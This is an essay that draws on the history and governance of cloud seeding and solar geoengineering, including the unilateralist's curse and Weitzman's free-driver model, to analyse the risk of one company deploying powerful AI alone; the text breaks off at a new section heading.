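# Lessons from Weather Modification Governance for the Unilateral Deployment of Powerful AI

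## What weather modification is and why it is compared with powerful AI

Weather modification is the deliberate change of local or regional weather. Most of it is cloud seeding, in which an operator releases particles such as silver iodide or dry ice into clouds to make rain or snow form. Since 1946, governments, companies and scientists have seeded clouds for farmers, cities, power companies and armies, often without the consent of the people downwind and sometimes without their knowledge. Courts, legislatures and diplomats have tried to control the practice for almost as long.

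That record bears on artificial intelligence because, with both technologies, one actor may be able to go ahead while everybody else lives with the effects. Unilateral deployment means that an actor, such as a state, a company or a single team, uses a technology without the agreement of others who will bear its effects. In a small example from around 1950, New York City hired a rainmaker named Wallace Howell to fill its reservoirs. Any rain he made fell on communities in the Catskill Mountains, and they ended up fighting the city over flood damage, as the historian James Fleming (2006) recounts in *The pathological history of weather and climate modification*.

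Powerful AI (some writers say "transformative AI") means AI that can do much expert work on its own and that, when used by one actor, could alter other countries' security or economies. For example, a company might own a model that finds exploitable flaws in common software faster than anyone can repair them. The company could use it to change how safe a foreign bank or power grid is within days, without permission from anyone abroad.

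### How cloud seeding works

A cloud consists largely of droplets too small to fall. In a cold cloud, many of these droplets are supercooled, meaning that they are still liquid below freezing. Pure droplets can stay liquid down to about −38 °C. At warmer temperatures, ice can form only on certain kinds of airborne particles, called ice nuclei. Clouds colder than about −10 °C tend to contain enough ice nuclei, but warmer clouds often don't, so their water stays aloft.

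The operator supplies the missing nuclei. Silver iodide works because its molecules have nearly the same hexagonal arrangement as those of ice, so water freezes onto it readily. Dry ice instead chills the air so much that ice forms without any particle.

Once a few ice crystals exist, they grow with water that evaporates from the droplets. Water molecules escape more easily from liquid than from ice, so ice is in balance with the air at a lower vapour pressure than liquid is. When the actual pressure lies between the two, the droplets evaporate and their vapour settles on the ice. This is the Wegener–Bergeron–Findeisen process, which moves the cloud's existing water from many tiny droplets into fewer, larger crystals. The crystals grow further by colliding with droplets, which freeze onto them, and by sticking to one another, until they are heavy enough to fall as snow, or as rain if they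 melt on the way down.

Ramelli, Henneberger and colleagues (2024), in *Repurposing weather modification for cloud research showcased by ice crystal growth*, observed the growth stage in winter cloud over the Swiss Plateau. They flew a drone with a burning flare back and forth across the wind, first two and then three kilometres upwind of a tethered balloon with an imaging instrument. At −5.2 °C, the instrument detected no ice crystals in the untreated cloud. In the seeded plume it detected up to 2,000 crystals per litre, the number of droplets fell, and at some moments no liquid remained. Crystals that had grown for 9.3 minutes were on average a third longer than those that had grown for 6.6 minutes. After the plume passed, the cloud returned to its earlier state.

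In 2017, an American team working in the mountains of Idaho had already followed the sequence from seeding to precipitation on the ground. In *Precipitation formation from orographic cloud seeding* (2018), French and colleagues describe this chain of events as unambiguous, but say their data don't settle how effective seeding is.

In clouds too warm for ice, operators use salts. The grains attract water and form drops, which collide and merge until they are large enough to reach the ground. Neither method makes a cloud, so drought years, when demand for seeding is highest, are the worst years for it, as Derek Blestrud of the utility Idaho Power explains in National Geographic's *Can This Army of Drones Solve the West's Water Crisis?* (2026). The gain is also modest at best. In the studies that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reviewed for *Cloud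 Seeding Technology* (2024), estimates of extra precipitation ranged from 0 to 20 percent.

### From a home freezer to drones

In 1891 the US government paid a patent lawyer, Robert Dryenforth, to set off explosives over Texas to make rain, on the theory that battles bring rain. Modern weather modification began in 1946 at the General Electric Research Laboratory in Schenectady, New York. Vincent Schaefer put dry ice into a home freezer he was using as a cloud chamber, to cool it down, and saw his breath turn into ice crystals. Within a month his colleague Bernard Vonnegut found that silver iodide smoke had a similar effect. That November Schaefer dropped six pounds of dry ice from a rented aeroplane into a cloud over the Berkshires and left streaks of snow along a three-mile path. Irving Langmuir, the Nobel laureate who directed the work, telephoned the *New York Times* before the plane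 had landed.

Langmuir was soon talking of redirecting hurricanes and turning the deserts of the Southwest into farmland. But his employer, General Electric, feared lawsuits over side effects and handed the research to the military. General George Kenney, who commanded the Strategic Air Command, said that the nation that first learned to control the time and place of precipitation would "dominate the globe". Planners noticed that the prevailing winds would carry clouds seeded over Europe across the Soviet Union, and that they could do the seeding in secret. In 1954 President Eisenhower's weather adviser, Howard Orville, described how aircraft might remove moisture from clouds before the clouds reached an enemy's fields. The US Air Force seeded clouds over Southeast Asia from 1967 to 1972 in the secret Operation Popeye, and the scandal helped bring about ENMOD, the 1977 treaty against hostile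 use of such techniques.

Commercial seeding spread faster than military seeding. According to Fleming, private operators were seeding nearly a tenth of the land area of the United States in the early 1950s, and farmers and water districts paid three to five million dollars a year for it. One operator, Irving Krick, covered 130 million acres at his peak. Most meteorologists were unconvinced. Kristine Harper's *Make It Rain* (2017) traces the enthusiasm in Washington to eminent outsiders such as Langmuir and the mathematician John von Neumann, whose reputations influenced politicians more than the doubts of forecasters who still struggled to predict the weather thirty-six hours ahead.

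Weather control reached its height in the 1960s with federal money, which was later cut. Spencer Weart, in the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes*, puts spending at more than $20 million a year in the early 1970s and dates the sharp cut to 1972–75. GAO places the cut in the 1980s, after inconclusive results, and finds that the government was still spending about $68 million (in 2024 dollars) in 1978. These accounts are largely compatible, because $20 million in the early 1970s was worth over $100 million in 2024 dollars, so spending fell sharply first and a smaller programme continued for some years. Weart also attributes the cut to the public having turned against meddling with nature. After a disastrous flood followed a government rainmaking operation in South Dakota in 1972, residents brought a class action, and somebody shot at a seeding aircraft.

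Seeding itself never stopped. In 2015 the World Meteorological Organization reported active programmes in at least 50 countries. China has the largest. It reportedly spent $2 billion between 2014 and 2021, and in 2020 it announced a plan to be able to modify the weather over half its territory by 2025. Saudi Arabia reported spending more than $256 million on the first year of a regional programme in 2022, and the United Arab Emirates funds both research and operations. Nine US states had active programmes in 2024, the year Tennessee banned the practice. Utah spends the most of the states that pay for seeding directly, and Aspen Public Radio (2026) reported a recent allocation of $16 million there.

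Rainmaker, which Augustus Doricko founded in 2023, is also a new kind of operator in the American West. It has $100 million in backing and releases its particles from custom-built drones. The company told National Geographic that its operations in early 2026 had produced 143 million gallons of water, but Katja Friedrich, an atmospheric scientist who worked on the 2017 Idaho experiment, is sceptical of its figures.

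### Why solar geoengineering is a different matter

People often confuse cloud seeding with solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, chiefly with reflective particles in the stratosphere. Their effects have little in common, but the law can add to the confusion. The 1972 US statute that requires operators to report weather modification covers any activity intended to change the atmosphere artificially, and federal officials take that to include solar geoengineering.

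Cloud seeding needs a suitable cloud, affects the weather in a valley or a mountain range, and wears off quickly. Solar geoengineering needs no particular weather and would affect the whole planet. It also looks cheap for what it does. In 1974 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated that a few flights a day burning sulphur in the stratosphere could offset global warming. In 1997 the physicist Edward Teller estimated that a stratospheric sunscreen would cost a billion dollars a year. Teller was an enthusiast and many distrusted him, but later calculations also found the method affordable. Even doubled for inflation, his figure is less than ten times what Saudi Arabia reported spending on one year of regional seeding. The American Institute of Physics history concludes that a single nation, or even a private group, could do it.

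The possible harm is on the same scale. Early computer studies suggested that sulphate particles might shut down the Asian monsoons. An actor who began releasing them would have to continue, perhaps for centuries, because if they stopped for a decade or so, the warming the particles had masked would return abruptly. By contrast, the cloud in the Swiss experiment recovered as soon as the plume had passed.

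Neither cloud seeding nor solar geoengineering is a complete stand-in for powerful AI. People have tried to regulate cloud seeding for eighty years, but its effects are weak, and a rule that failed to stop rainmakers may have failed partly because their work had little effect. Solar geoengineering could have the far-reaching effects that people fear from powerful AI, but nobody has yet deployed it on a scale that could cool the planet.

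### Von Neumann's essay of 1955

The worry that one country's peaceful intervention could affect all the others arose over weather well before it arose over AI. At the end of 1945, von Neumann called a group of leading scientists to Princeton, where they agreed that deliberate weather modification might be possible and might matter in the next war, for instance by ruining Soviet harvests with drought. Ten years later, when he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, *Fortune* published his reflections on where technology was heading.

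In *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann observed that people had usually used faster machines to do larger things over a larger territory, rather than to do the same things in less time. He attributed this to human reaction times and habits, which are more or less fixed. The expansion was tolerable as long as there was more territory to expand into. By the 1950s the territory affected was approaching the size of the earth, while political authority still stopped at national borders.

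Weather and climate control gave him his most extreme case. He thought that people could melt ice fields by spreading microscopic layers of coloured matter over them, for about what it had cost to build the railways. He also noted that if the dust from the 1883 Krakatoa eruption had stayed in the stratosphere for fifteen years instead of about three, it might have cooled the world by six degrees. Solar geoengineering relies on the same principle. He thought that measures in the Arctic might control the weather of temperate countries, and that measures in one temperate region might critically affect another a quarter of the way round the globe. All this, he wrote, would bind the affairs of all countries together "more thoroughly than the threat of a nuclear or any other war". The comparison makes sense because climate control affects other countries even when it works as its owner intends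 and the owner means no harm, whereas a nuclear weapon reaches them in an attack.

He grouped climate control with cheap nuclear energy, better communications and automation, by which he meant electronic machines for calculation, planning and industrial control. He claimed that each was useful but could also serve for destruction, and that the more useful it was, the more it could destabilise. He also claimed that each tended to produce effects that could be projected from any point on earth to any other. Powerful AI, as a far stronger form of automation, would belong in the same group if it has those traits, though he did not anticipate in the essay machines that do expert work on their own.

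Von Neumann rejected a ban on the dangerous technologies because he thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely related to be separated for long. A ban would also reward whoever broke it, so it would need worldwide enforcement, and an authority strong enough to provide that could exist only if nations had already settled their differences. He also thought prohibition was contrary to the whole spirit of industrial civilisation. Instead of a ban, he offered only a long series of small, correct decisions and "suitable new political forms and procedures", which he did not try to describe.

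He was wrong about weather modification, or at least very early. He expected intervention on a scale difficult to imagine within a few decades, but seventy years later the best-understood kind of cloud seeding adds between 0 and 20% to a snowfall. He did warn that most first guesses about such changes turn out wrong. His argument about borders requires only a technology that is worth having for its own sake and whose effects reach people who didn't choose it, so it doesn't depend on his forecast.

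### The questions such a technology raises

Even weak weather modification has started disputes between states. In 2018 an Iranian general accused Israel and others of working to stop Iranian clouds from raining. *Why the atmosphere could become the next geopolitical battleground* (Razdan, 2026) reports growing unease in several nations about the use of weather tools in cross-border rivalries. These disputes keep raising the same few questions, which could also be put to a company about to switch on a powerful AI system.

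Who can act depends on how much money, skill and equipment the technology takes, and on whether a government can stop an operator on its own soil. Who is harmed, and are they the same people who stand to gain? If a farmer loses a crop or a country loses an industry, who can prove that the intervention was the cause, when droughts and recessions also happen without it? Who must be told, how much must they be told, and must they be told before or after the operation? If they object, must the operator stop?

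## Why one actor can end up deciding for everyone

When any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the most optimistic of them decides for the rest. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that this happens even when all the actors mean well. In one of their examples, on solar geoengineering, any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could lower the earth's temperature by almost 1 °C with sulphate particles, and each decides separately whether to do so. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, which cools the planet for all twenty.

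The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse, a problem in auctions. If bidders' estimates of an item's worth are right on average, the highest bidder has probably guessed too high and pays too much, and this gets worse as more people bid. In the same way, the more actors there are who could do a harmful thing, the more likely it is that at least one has misjudged it badly enough to do it. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, which had virtually none. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

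### The arithmetic of the curse

Suppose an act has some true value for the common good, where zero means it makes no difference. Nobody knows this value. Each of N actors forms an estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. If the act is bad and each actor has a chance p of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that all N hold back is (1 − p)ᴺ, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

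Now suppose the true value is −1, so the act is harmful, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An actor wrongly judges the act beneficial if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The table compares letting any actor act alone with requiring approval by a majority vote (at least six of ten, for example).

| Actors able to act alone | Chance that at least one acts | Chance that a majority approves |
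|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 10 | 82% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 97% | under 0.01% |

The actors in the right-hand column are no wiser than those in the middle one. The vote works because the outcome depends on the median estimate, whereas when each actor is free to act alone, it depends on the highest.

The same arithmetic applies when everyone has to agree. If a beneficial act, with a true value of +1, needs the consent of all ten actors, each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so the chance that at least one blocks it is again 82%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the example of a treaty that takes effect only once every signatory has ratified it. Requiring only six of the ten to agree would block the good act about 1% of the time. So the case against letting anyone act alone does not by itself justify giving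 everyone a veto.

The strength of the curse depends on how bad the act is compared with how widely the estimates vary. If the true value is −3 and the errors stay the same size, the chance that at least one of ten actors goes ahead is only about 1%, because few would mistake such a harmful act for a good one. If the errors also become three times as large, the chance is back at 82%. The curse is therefore dangerous when the harm is real but well-informed people can honestly disagree about it.

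The actors' independence also matters. If all ten relied on the same faulty forecast, they would behave like one actor, and the chance that someone acts would fall back to 16%. But a vote wouldn't help then, because all ten votes would contain the same mistake.

### Three ways to hold back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an actor who cares about the common good should become less likely to act alone, or to block others alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They describe three ways to do this.

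The most obvious remedy is for the actors to talk. If they pool their data and reasoning, they may come to agree, and their joint estimate will be better than any one actor's. But this takes time, and the actors may not know of each other's existence. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as when scientists have to decide whether to publish a method for making a virus more transmissible. And people who have all the same information often still disagree.

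An actor can also correct its own estimate without talking to the others. Its decision changes the outcome only if all the others hold back, and in that case its estimate is probably the highest in the group. So it should ask what the act is likely to be worth given that it is the most optimistic. Sensible bidders at auctions do much the same when they bid below their own estimates. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for acting if acts are good as often as they are bad and their true values vary as widely as the errors in the estimates. With two actors, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on an estimate above about 1.

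In the worked example, if each of four actors goes ahead only when it estimates the act's value to be above 1, the chance that at least one does the harmful thing falls from about 50% to 9%. An act with a true value of +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time, because only one actor has to estimate its value above 1. The rule is a good tradeoff, but it requires each actor to know how many others there are and how unreliable everyone's judgments are. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually apply it.

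The remaining way is to keep one's own opinion but defer to the group when acting, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that picks one decision-maker will do. If only the tallest person may decide, for example, the chance of the harmful act is 16% however many people there are. Nobody would accept that rule, so they suggest more plausible ones, such as obeying existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote, or, if no vote is possible, acting only if one believes a majority would approve.

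These rules have gaps where the technology crosses borders. If every scientist obeys their own country's law, the countries become the actors, and the most optimistic government decides. It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a vote among those able to act, mainly because that group is easy to identify. But some actors lack the ability only because they thought the technology was a bad idea and never developed it, so this vote would be biased towards approval. It would also exclude the millions of people whom the act would affect.

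### Has acting alone usually been a bad thing?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history poses some difficulty for the principle of conformity. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Taken literally, the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call embarrassing for their argument. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the US government's secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so a vote among them would have gone against leaking.

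"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several possible explanations for why history seems to favor people who acted alone. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the ones who did damage. Or past societies may have been so deferential that the curse helped by pushing the other way, in which case removing it would help only if the excessive deference has gone too. Or humanity may have been lucky. Luck should even out over so many centuries, but all those gambles may have amounted to one big bet on science and innovation, and a single bet can easily pay off.

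*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay from an online forum, takes the concession further. It adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false, to the list of people who did good by acting alone. It argues that so many things already hold people back (conformity, loyalty, punishment, the difficulty of finding better ways to do things) that another general reason to defer to others would slow progress everywhere. Where special caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, it argues that the dangers are already well known and that altruists acting alone are a minor part of the problem. It concludes that those who want restraint should argue from specific harms.

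The essay is persuasive about ideas and moral dissent, but most of its heroes don't fit the model. Bostrom and colleagues assume that all the actors want the common good and only estimate it differently, whereas Tubman and the slaveholders who opposed her had different goals. A reader's comment below the essay makes the same point about Galileo and Ellsberg. This assumption also limits how widely the curse applies, because few governments or companies act for the common good alone. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, finds that states and private firms increasingly appear to pursue solar geoengineering to gain a strategic edge.

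The essay also assumes that people understand the dangers wherever caution is necessary. But experts who have seen the same evidence disagree about how dangerous powerful AI is, and in the model a wide spread of estimates makes the curse strong.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the unilateralist's curse but argues that societies have built institutions that contain it without anybody having to reason about it. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on to the next stage of testing, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Markets even need entrepreneurs who believe in projects that most people think worthless. Armstrong reckons that a city could afford to put sulphates into the stratosphere, but it seems very unlikely that one would do so against the wishes of the rest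 of the world, since experience with pollution suggests long and tedious international negotiations instead.

He names three areas where the protection fails. The first is rare disasters, because institutions have had no practice with them and people must rely on theoretical models that give widely differing answers. The second is poorly regulated fields, and he cites the leaded petrol of the 1920s, which no government of the time was equipped to stop. The third is new technologies, especially when a large company can reach so many people so quickly that regulators can't undo the result. His example is a way of automating an entire profession. He places future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three areas. Ten years on, AI has more rules, but his test is whether those rules were ready before the technology arrived, and mostly they were not.

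### The free driver

The unilateralist's curse depends on somebody making a mistake, but the economist Martin Weitzman described a related problem in which nobody does. Free riders want a benefit, such as lower carbon emissions, but leave others to pay for it, so too little is supplied. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, argues that solar geoengineering has the opposite problem of oversupply because it is so cheap. He cites a cost of about $8 billion a year for offsetting this century's projected warming.

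In his model, each country has a preferred amount of cooling and can add particles at no cost to itself. He assumes that counteracting geoengineering is difficult, so nobody can remove the particles. Countries that want more cooling keep adding particles until the country that wants the most is satisfied. He calls that country the dominant free driver. Every other country gets more cooling than it wants, and talking won't help because the countries disagree about what they want, not about the facts.

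In a made-up example, five countries with equal populations want cooling of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5 °C. If each is free to act alone, they get 1.5 °C. Weitzman assumes that too much cooling is worse than too little and suggests, "somewhat arbitrarily", that it is three times as bad. With that weighting, the countries' combined loss is 3.6 units at 1.5 °C and about 0.7 with no cooling. The free driver in this example leaves the world much worse off than if the technology didn't exist, though Weitzman notes that with other preferences the reverse could be true.

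He proposes a vote in which any increase in cooling needs the approval of three quarters of the world's population, while one quarter is enough to reduce it. The five countries would then settle on 0.2 °C, because four of them would support going from zero to 0.2, which is enough, but only three would support going on to 0.4. He proves that, under his assumptions, the best voting threshold always depends on how much worse too much cooling is than too little. If both were equally bad, a simple majority would do. He calls his own proposal naïve, since almost no international votes are binding.

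### Could anyone really act alone?

Weitzman wrote that any determined country with even a medium-sized economy could put up a sunshade "if unopposed". Much of the argument since then has been about that condition. Horton had already argued in *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism* (2011) that the fear of a rogue state was largely misplaced and came more from unexamined assumptions than from analysis of the situation states face. He thought international politics was more likely to push states to cooperate than to encourage them to act alone.

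Horton returned to the question fourteen years later with an aviation specialist and a physicist. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) consider a deployment that would cool the planet by 1 °C by 2050, and estimate that it would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. Major economies could pay that, and perhaps even the largest companies and richest individuals could, so they think the obstacle is aircraft rather than money. A fleet of perhaps a hundred to several hundred planes would have to carry one to ten million tonnes of sulphur a year well above the altitude where ordinary airliners fly, and no such planes exist. The companies able to build them and their engines are in about ten countries, and they depend so heavily on their governments as customers that they would not do it against official wishes.

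Horton and colleagues then narrow the field from ten countries to two. They argue that only the United States and China have enough power to carry on when others strongly object, and that either could stop any of the remaining eight. India, for instance, depends on China for the ingredients of the medicines it exports. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (2018) describes a similar view, that threats might deter small states but the options for stopping a determined powerful state would be limited. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?*, published by Harvard's Salata Institute in November 2026, reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the earth's temperature. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment*, a guide for the general public, goes a little further and argues that constraints make acting alone less attractive even for the powerful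 countries.

All this is mainly a dispute about N, the number of actors to put into the formula. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each actor can go ahead whatever the others do, so a country that others could stop does not count toward N. In the earlier example, the harmful act is nearly certain if twenty nations qualify, but the chance is 82% if ten do and 29% if two do.

The lower count has two weak points. Horton and colleagues chose a very fast and large deployment, which they don't consider sensible. A slower one, or one over the poles, would need fewer planes, so more countries might manage it. They also assume both superpowers would care. If neither did, the other eight would have more freedom.

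Their historical evidence is mixed as well. They cite the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere as a case of superpowers jointly stopping a harmful activity. But France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, so it took the superpowers eleven and seventeen years to get what they wanted. In another of their cases, a superpower acted alone. In 1963 the US Air Force put a belt of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, despite protests from astronomers and a Soviet threat to destroy it. So a superpower could realistically deploy alone, even if a small country could not.

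Not everyone accepts that only governments can act. *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* (Reynolds and Wagner, 2019) considers whether environmental groups or individuals could cool the planet with many small high-altitude balloons. Luke Iseman, a startup founder who wants to cool the planet, told Noema in *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it". But if each balloon carried a kilogram of sulphur, even the low end of Horton and colleagues' range would take a billion balloons a year.

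A small group of countries is a more plausible deployer than one country acting alone. Resources' *Addressing Social Science Questions about Solar Radiation Modification* describes new modelling in which a "club" of a few nations could cooperate to cool the whole planet. The members would have to agree, which would remove some of the error in any one country's judgment, but countries outside the club would have no more say than if one country acted alone.

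So far nobody has acted. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit by mid-century at $1–10 trillion, and attributes the restraint largely to scientists' opposition to the research that would show whether the risks are small. If ten countries had each decided independently, with a 16% chance of going ahead, it would be surprising that none had. But none of them yet has the planes, so their restraint is weak evidence of what they would do if they had them.

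### How many actors there are

A great many actors can seed clouds, and the price is low. Besides the fifty or more countries with programmes, American states, power companies, water districts and farmers pay for their own seeding. By Fleming's figures, American customers paid roughly two cents an acre in the early 1950s. Given the unilateralist's curse, we would expect a lot of seeding whether or not it was a good idea, and that is what happened. A farmer needed only one rainmaker who believed in it, however many meteorologists had doubts. The damage stayed limited because the effects were weak, local and brief.

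Solar geoengineering has far fewer possible actors, between two and ten for a large deployment, and a far larger effect. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), by staff of the geoengineering company Stardust, notes that sustained cooling would need repeated injections for decades. The particles last only one to two years, according to *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a study of geoengineering's effect on asset prices. A government that goes ahead alone must therefore renew its decision every year, and others have years to change its mind. This weakens the unilateralist's curse, which is worst when an act is irreversible. The protection fades if deployment continues long enough that stopping suddenly would itself be dangerous.

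The number of actors in AI changes over time. At the end of 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models. Very few others can compete, because training such a model takes a data centre full of specialised chips that costs billions of dollars. Having so few actors weakens the curse. In the worked example, at least one of three actors does the harmful thing 40% of the time, compared with 82% for ten actors. Three companies can also talk to each other easily, which is the simplest remedy Bostrom and colleagues describe. But a small group gains less from voting, since a vote among three lets the harmful act through 7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for ten.

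AI developers are also private companies, and the aircraft argument does not apply to them. Aerospace firms follow their governments because governments are their main customers. AI developers sell to businesses and the public worldwide, so they have no economic need to wait for official approval before they deploy a new model.

These three companies don't keep their lead for long. The best open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run, come mostly from China and are some months behind the strongest closed models. An ability that only three companies have today may therefore be available to many thousands of people and firms next year. This strengthens the curse, since N keeps growing for any given ability. If the three companies agreed to hold an ability back, they would delay its use by some months. That might be enough time to repair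 software flaws or prepare a defence, but it would not determine whether anyone ever uses the ability.

A release of weights is also permanent. A company that offers a model through its own servers can change the model, refuse a customer or shut the service down. Once it publishes the weights, people can download them, run the model without a connection to the developer, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can stop offering the download but can't delete the copies. Theft of the weights would have the same result without any decision by the developer. This permanence strengthens the curse more than the other facts about AI weaken it, because one release by the most optimistic developer also gives everybody else the power to act, for the cost of running a model instead of training one.

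The basic model from Bostrom and colleagues leaves out competition by assuming that the value of an act doesn't depend on who carries it out. A company that expects a rival to release a dangerous capability within months may reason that holding back would lose it customers and prevent nothing, so it might go ahead even if it thinks the result will be bad. Weitzman's free driver is a closer comparison. If other developers feel they must keep up, the one willing to accept the most risk sets the level of risk for all of them.

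## Proving what an intervention caused

Anyone who wants to stop an actor that has gone ahead alone, or make it pay for the harm, usually has to establish attribution, meaning that its intervention caused a particular effect. Attribution is hard with weather because rain also falls without seeding. If a farmer pays for seeding in a dry May and June is wet, June might have been wet anyway, and nobody can rerun the month without the seeding.

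Before-and-after comparisons also make rainmakers look more effective than they are. People hire them in droughts, and droughts end, so even a rainmaker who did nothing would often seem to succeed. Comparing seeded with unseeded clouds has a similar problem, because operators sensibly choose to seed clouds that look ready to rain. If the seeded clouds then produce more rain, part of the difference is due to that choice.

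### The coin toss

A randomised seeding trial deals with both problems. The experimenters choose a target area, where they hope extra snow will fall, and a control area with similar weather that the seeding material shouldn't reach. They define a suitable storm in advance, and each time one arrives, they decide at random whether to seed it. The unseeded storms show how much snow the target normally gets compared with the control. If the target consistently gets more snow in seeded storms than that comparison predicts, the seeding is probably the reason.

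This takes many storms. Suppose snowfall varies from storm to storm with a standard deviation of half its average, and the experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 95% confidence level. The table shows roughly how many storms they need in total, first without a control area and then with one that accounts for four fifths of the natural variation.

| True increase from seeding | Storms needed, no control area | Storms needed, good control area |
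|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 40 |
| 10% | 800 | 160 |
| 3% | 8,700 | 1,700 |

The number of storms needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of the effect's size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many storms. In Wyoming, a randomised project over two mountain ranges took six years to collect 118 usable cases. At that pace, collecting 1,700 storms would take almost ninety years.

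GAO reports that the Wyoming project found an average increase of 3%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A trial of that size could easily miss a small real effect, so the result doesn't mean seeding failed. An evaluation of North Dakota's programme from 1977 to 2018 also found an average increase of 3%, but could not statistically establish any effect in seven of its nine cases. GAO cites a 2022 review that found that press reports, official reports and scientific papers often quote a gain of 5 to 15% and rarely mention the uncertainty.

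GAO's range of 0 to 20% comes from the World Meteorological Organization and applies to winter clouds over mountains, the type scientists understand best. The organization gives no range for summer clouds. Percentages can also mislead. If seeding adds 0.2 inches to a storm, that is a 200% increase when the storm would have dropped 0.1 inches and a 20% increase when it would have dropped 1 inch.

GAO's interviewees also said trials are getting harder, because climate change makes past storms a poorer guide to how much precipitation would have fallen without seeding, and because the spread of seeding makes it harder to find a nearby unseeded area for comparison. Many operators never try to measure what their seeding caused. Some contracts require them to report only the number of seeding operations, and operators who evaluate their own work have an incentive to find results that will get their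 contracts renewed.

Evidence about the effects of cloud seeding is most limited outside the target area, where there are few instruments. Some studies suggest that seeding slightly increases precipitation there, and others suggest a slight decrease. People there are the most likely to complain that seeding took their rain, but they have the least data to support the claim, and operators have little to refute it with.

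### Hurricane Debbie

Project Stormfury, which the US government ran from 1962 to 1983, tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding clouds, but it did not choose at random which storms to seed. A hurricane's strongest winds blow in the eyewall, the ring of cloud around the calm centre. The scientists proposed to seed the clouds just outside this ring so that they would grow and form a new eyewall further out. The air would then circle more slowly, as a spinning skater does when she stretches out her arms. Damage rises so steeply with wind speed that slowing the winds by even 10% would have been worthwhile.

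The best result came from Hurricane Debbie in August 1969. *50th Anniversary of Hurricane Debbie seeding*, from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, reports that navy jets dropped canisters of burning silver iodide into the storm on 18 August, every two hours from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. Its peak winds fell from 98 knots to 68. The jets did not seed the storm the next day, and by 20 August the winds were back at 99 knots. They seeded it again that day, and the winds fell to 84 knots.

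The winds fell, recovered and fell again in step with the seeding, which is about as persuasive as a before-and-after comparison can be. The Stormfury scientists still warned that they would need many more experiments to separate their own effect from natural changes. The National Weather Service's *Almost Science Fiction* puts the number at several hundred. The project seeded only four hurricanes, on eight days in total, and none after 1971.

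On four of the eight days of seeding, the winds dropped by 10 to 30%. According to NOAA, the team blamed the lack of response on the other four days on faulty seeding or a poor choice of storm. Under that reasoning, a drop in the wind supported the theory, but no result could count against it. Project Stormfury's annual report for 1969 lists two eligible storms, Debbie and Inga, and explains that the team passed over Inga partly because it was weak and had poorly formed eyewall clouds. Those reasons were sensible, but they left the project without a comparable hurricane that it had deliberately not seeded.

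Observations of unseeded hurricanes eventually provided the missing comparison. Four government scientists re-examined the project in 1985, and NOAA's *30th Anniversary of Project STORMFURY evaluation article* summarises what they found. Even without seeding, intense hurricanes often grow a second eyewall that replaces the first, and their winds weaken in the process. This was the same change the experimenters had predicted seeding would cause. Hurricanes also contain plenty of natural ice and very little supercooled water, so the silver iodide had almost nothing to freeze.

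A later review of the records suggests that Debbie's weakening began before the jets arrived. Delgado and Landsea, in *1966 Atlantic Hurricane Database Reanalysis*, which also covers 1969, find that the storm's central pressure was rising (a sign of weakening) and its eye was widening from the evening of 17 August, Puerto Rico time. The pressure rose from 966 to 971 millibars by about eight the next morning, an hour before the first seeding. They conclude that Debbie seems to have gone through a natural eyewall cycle on 18 and 19 August. The evidence on the second drop is less clear. Aircraft reported two eyewalls late on 20 August, but Debbie did not regain its strength afterwards, so it does not seem to have completed a second cycle. NOAA concludes that nobody can say whether the seeding had any effect.

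### Snow in the shape of a flight path

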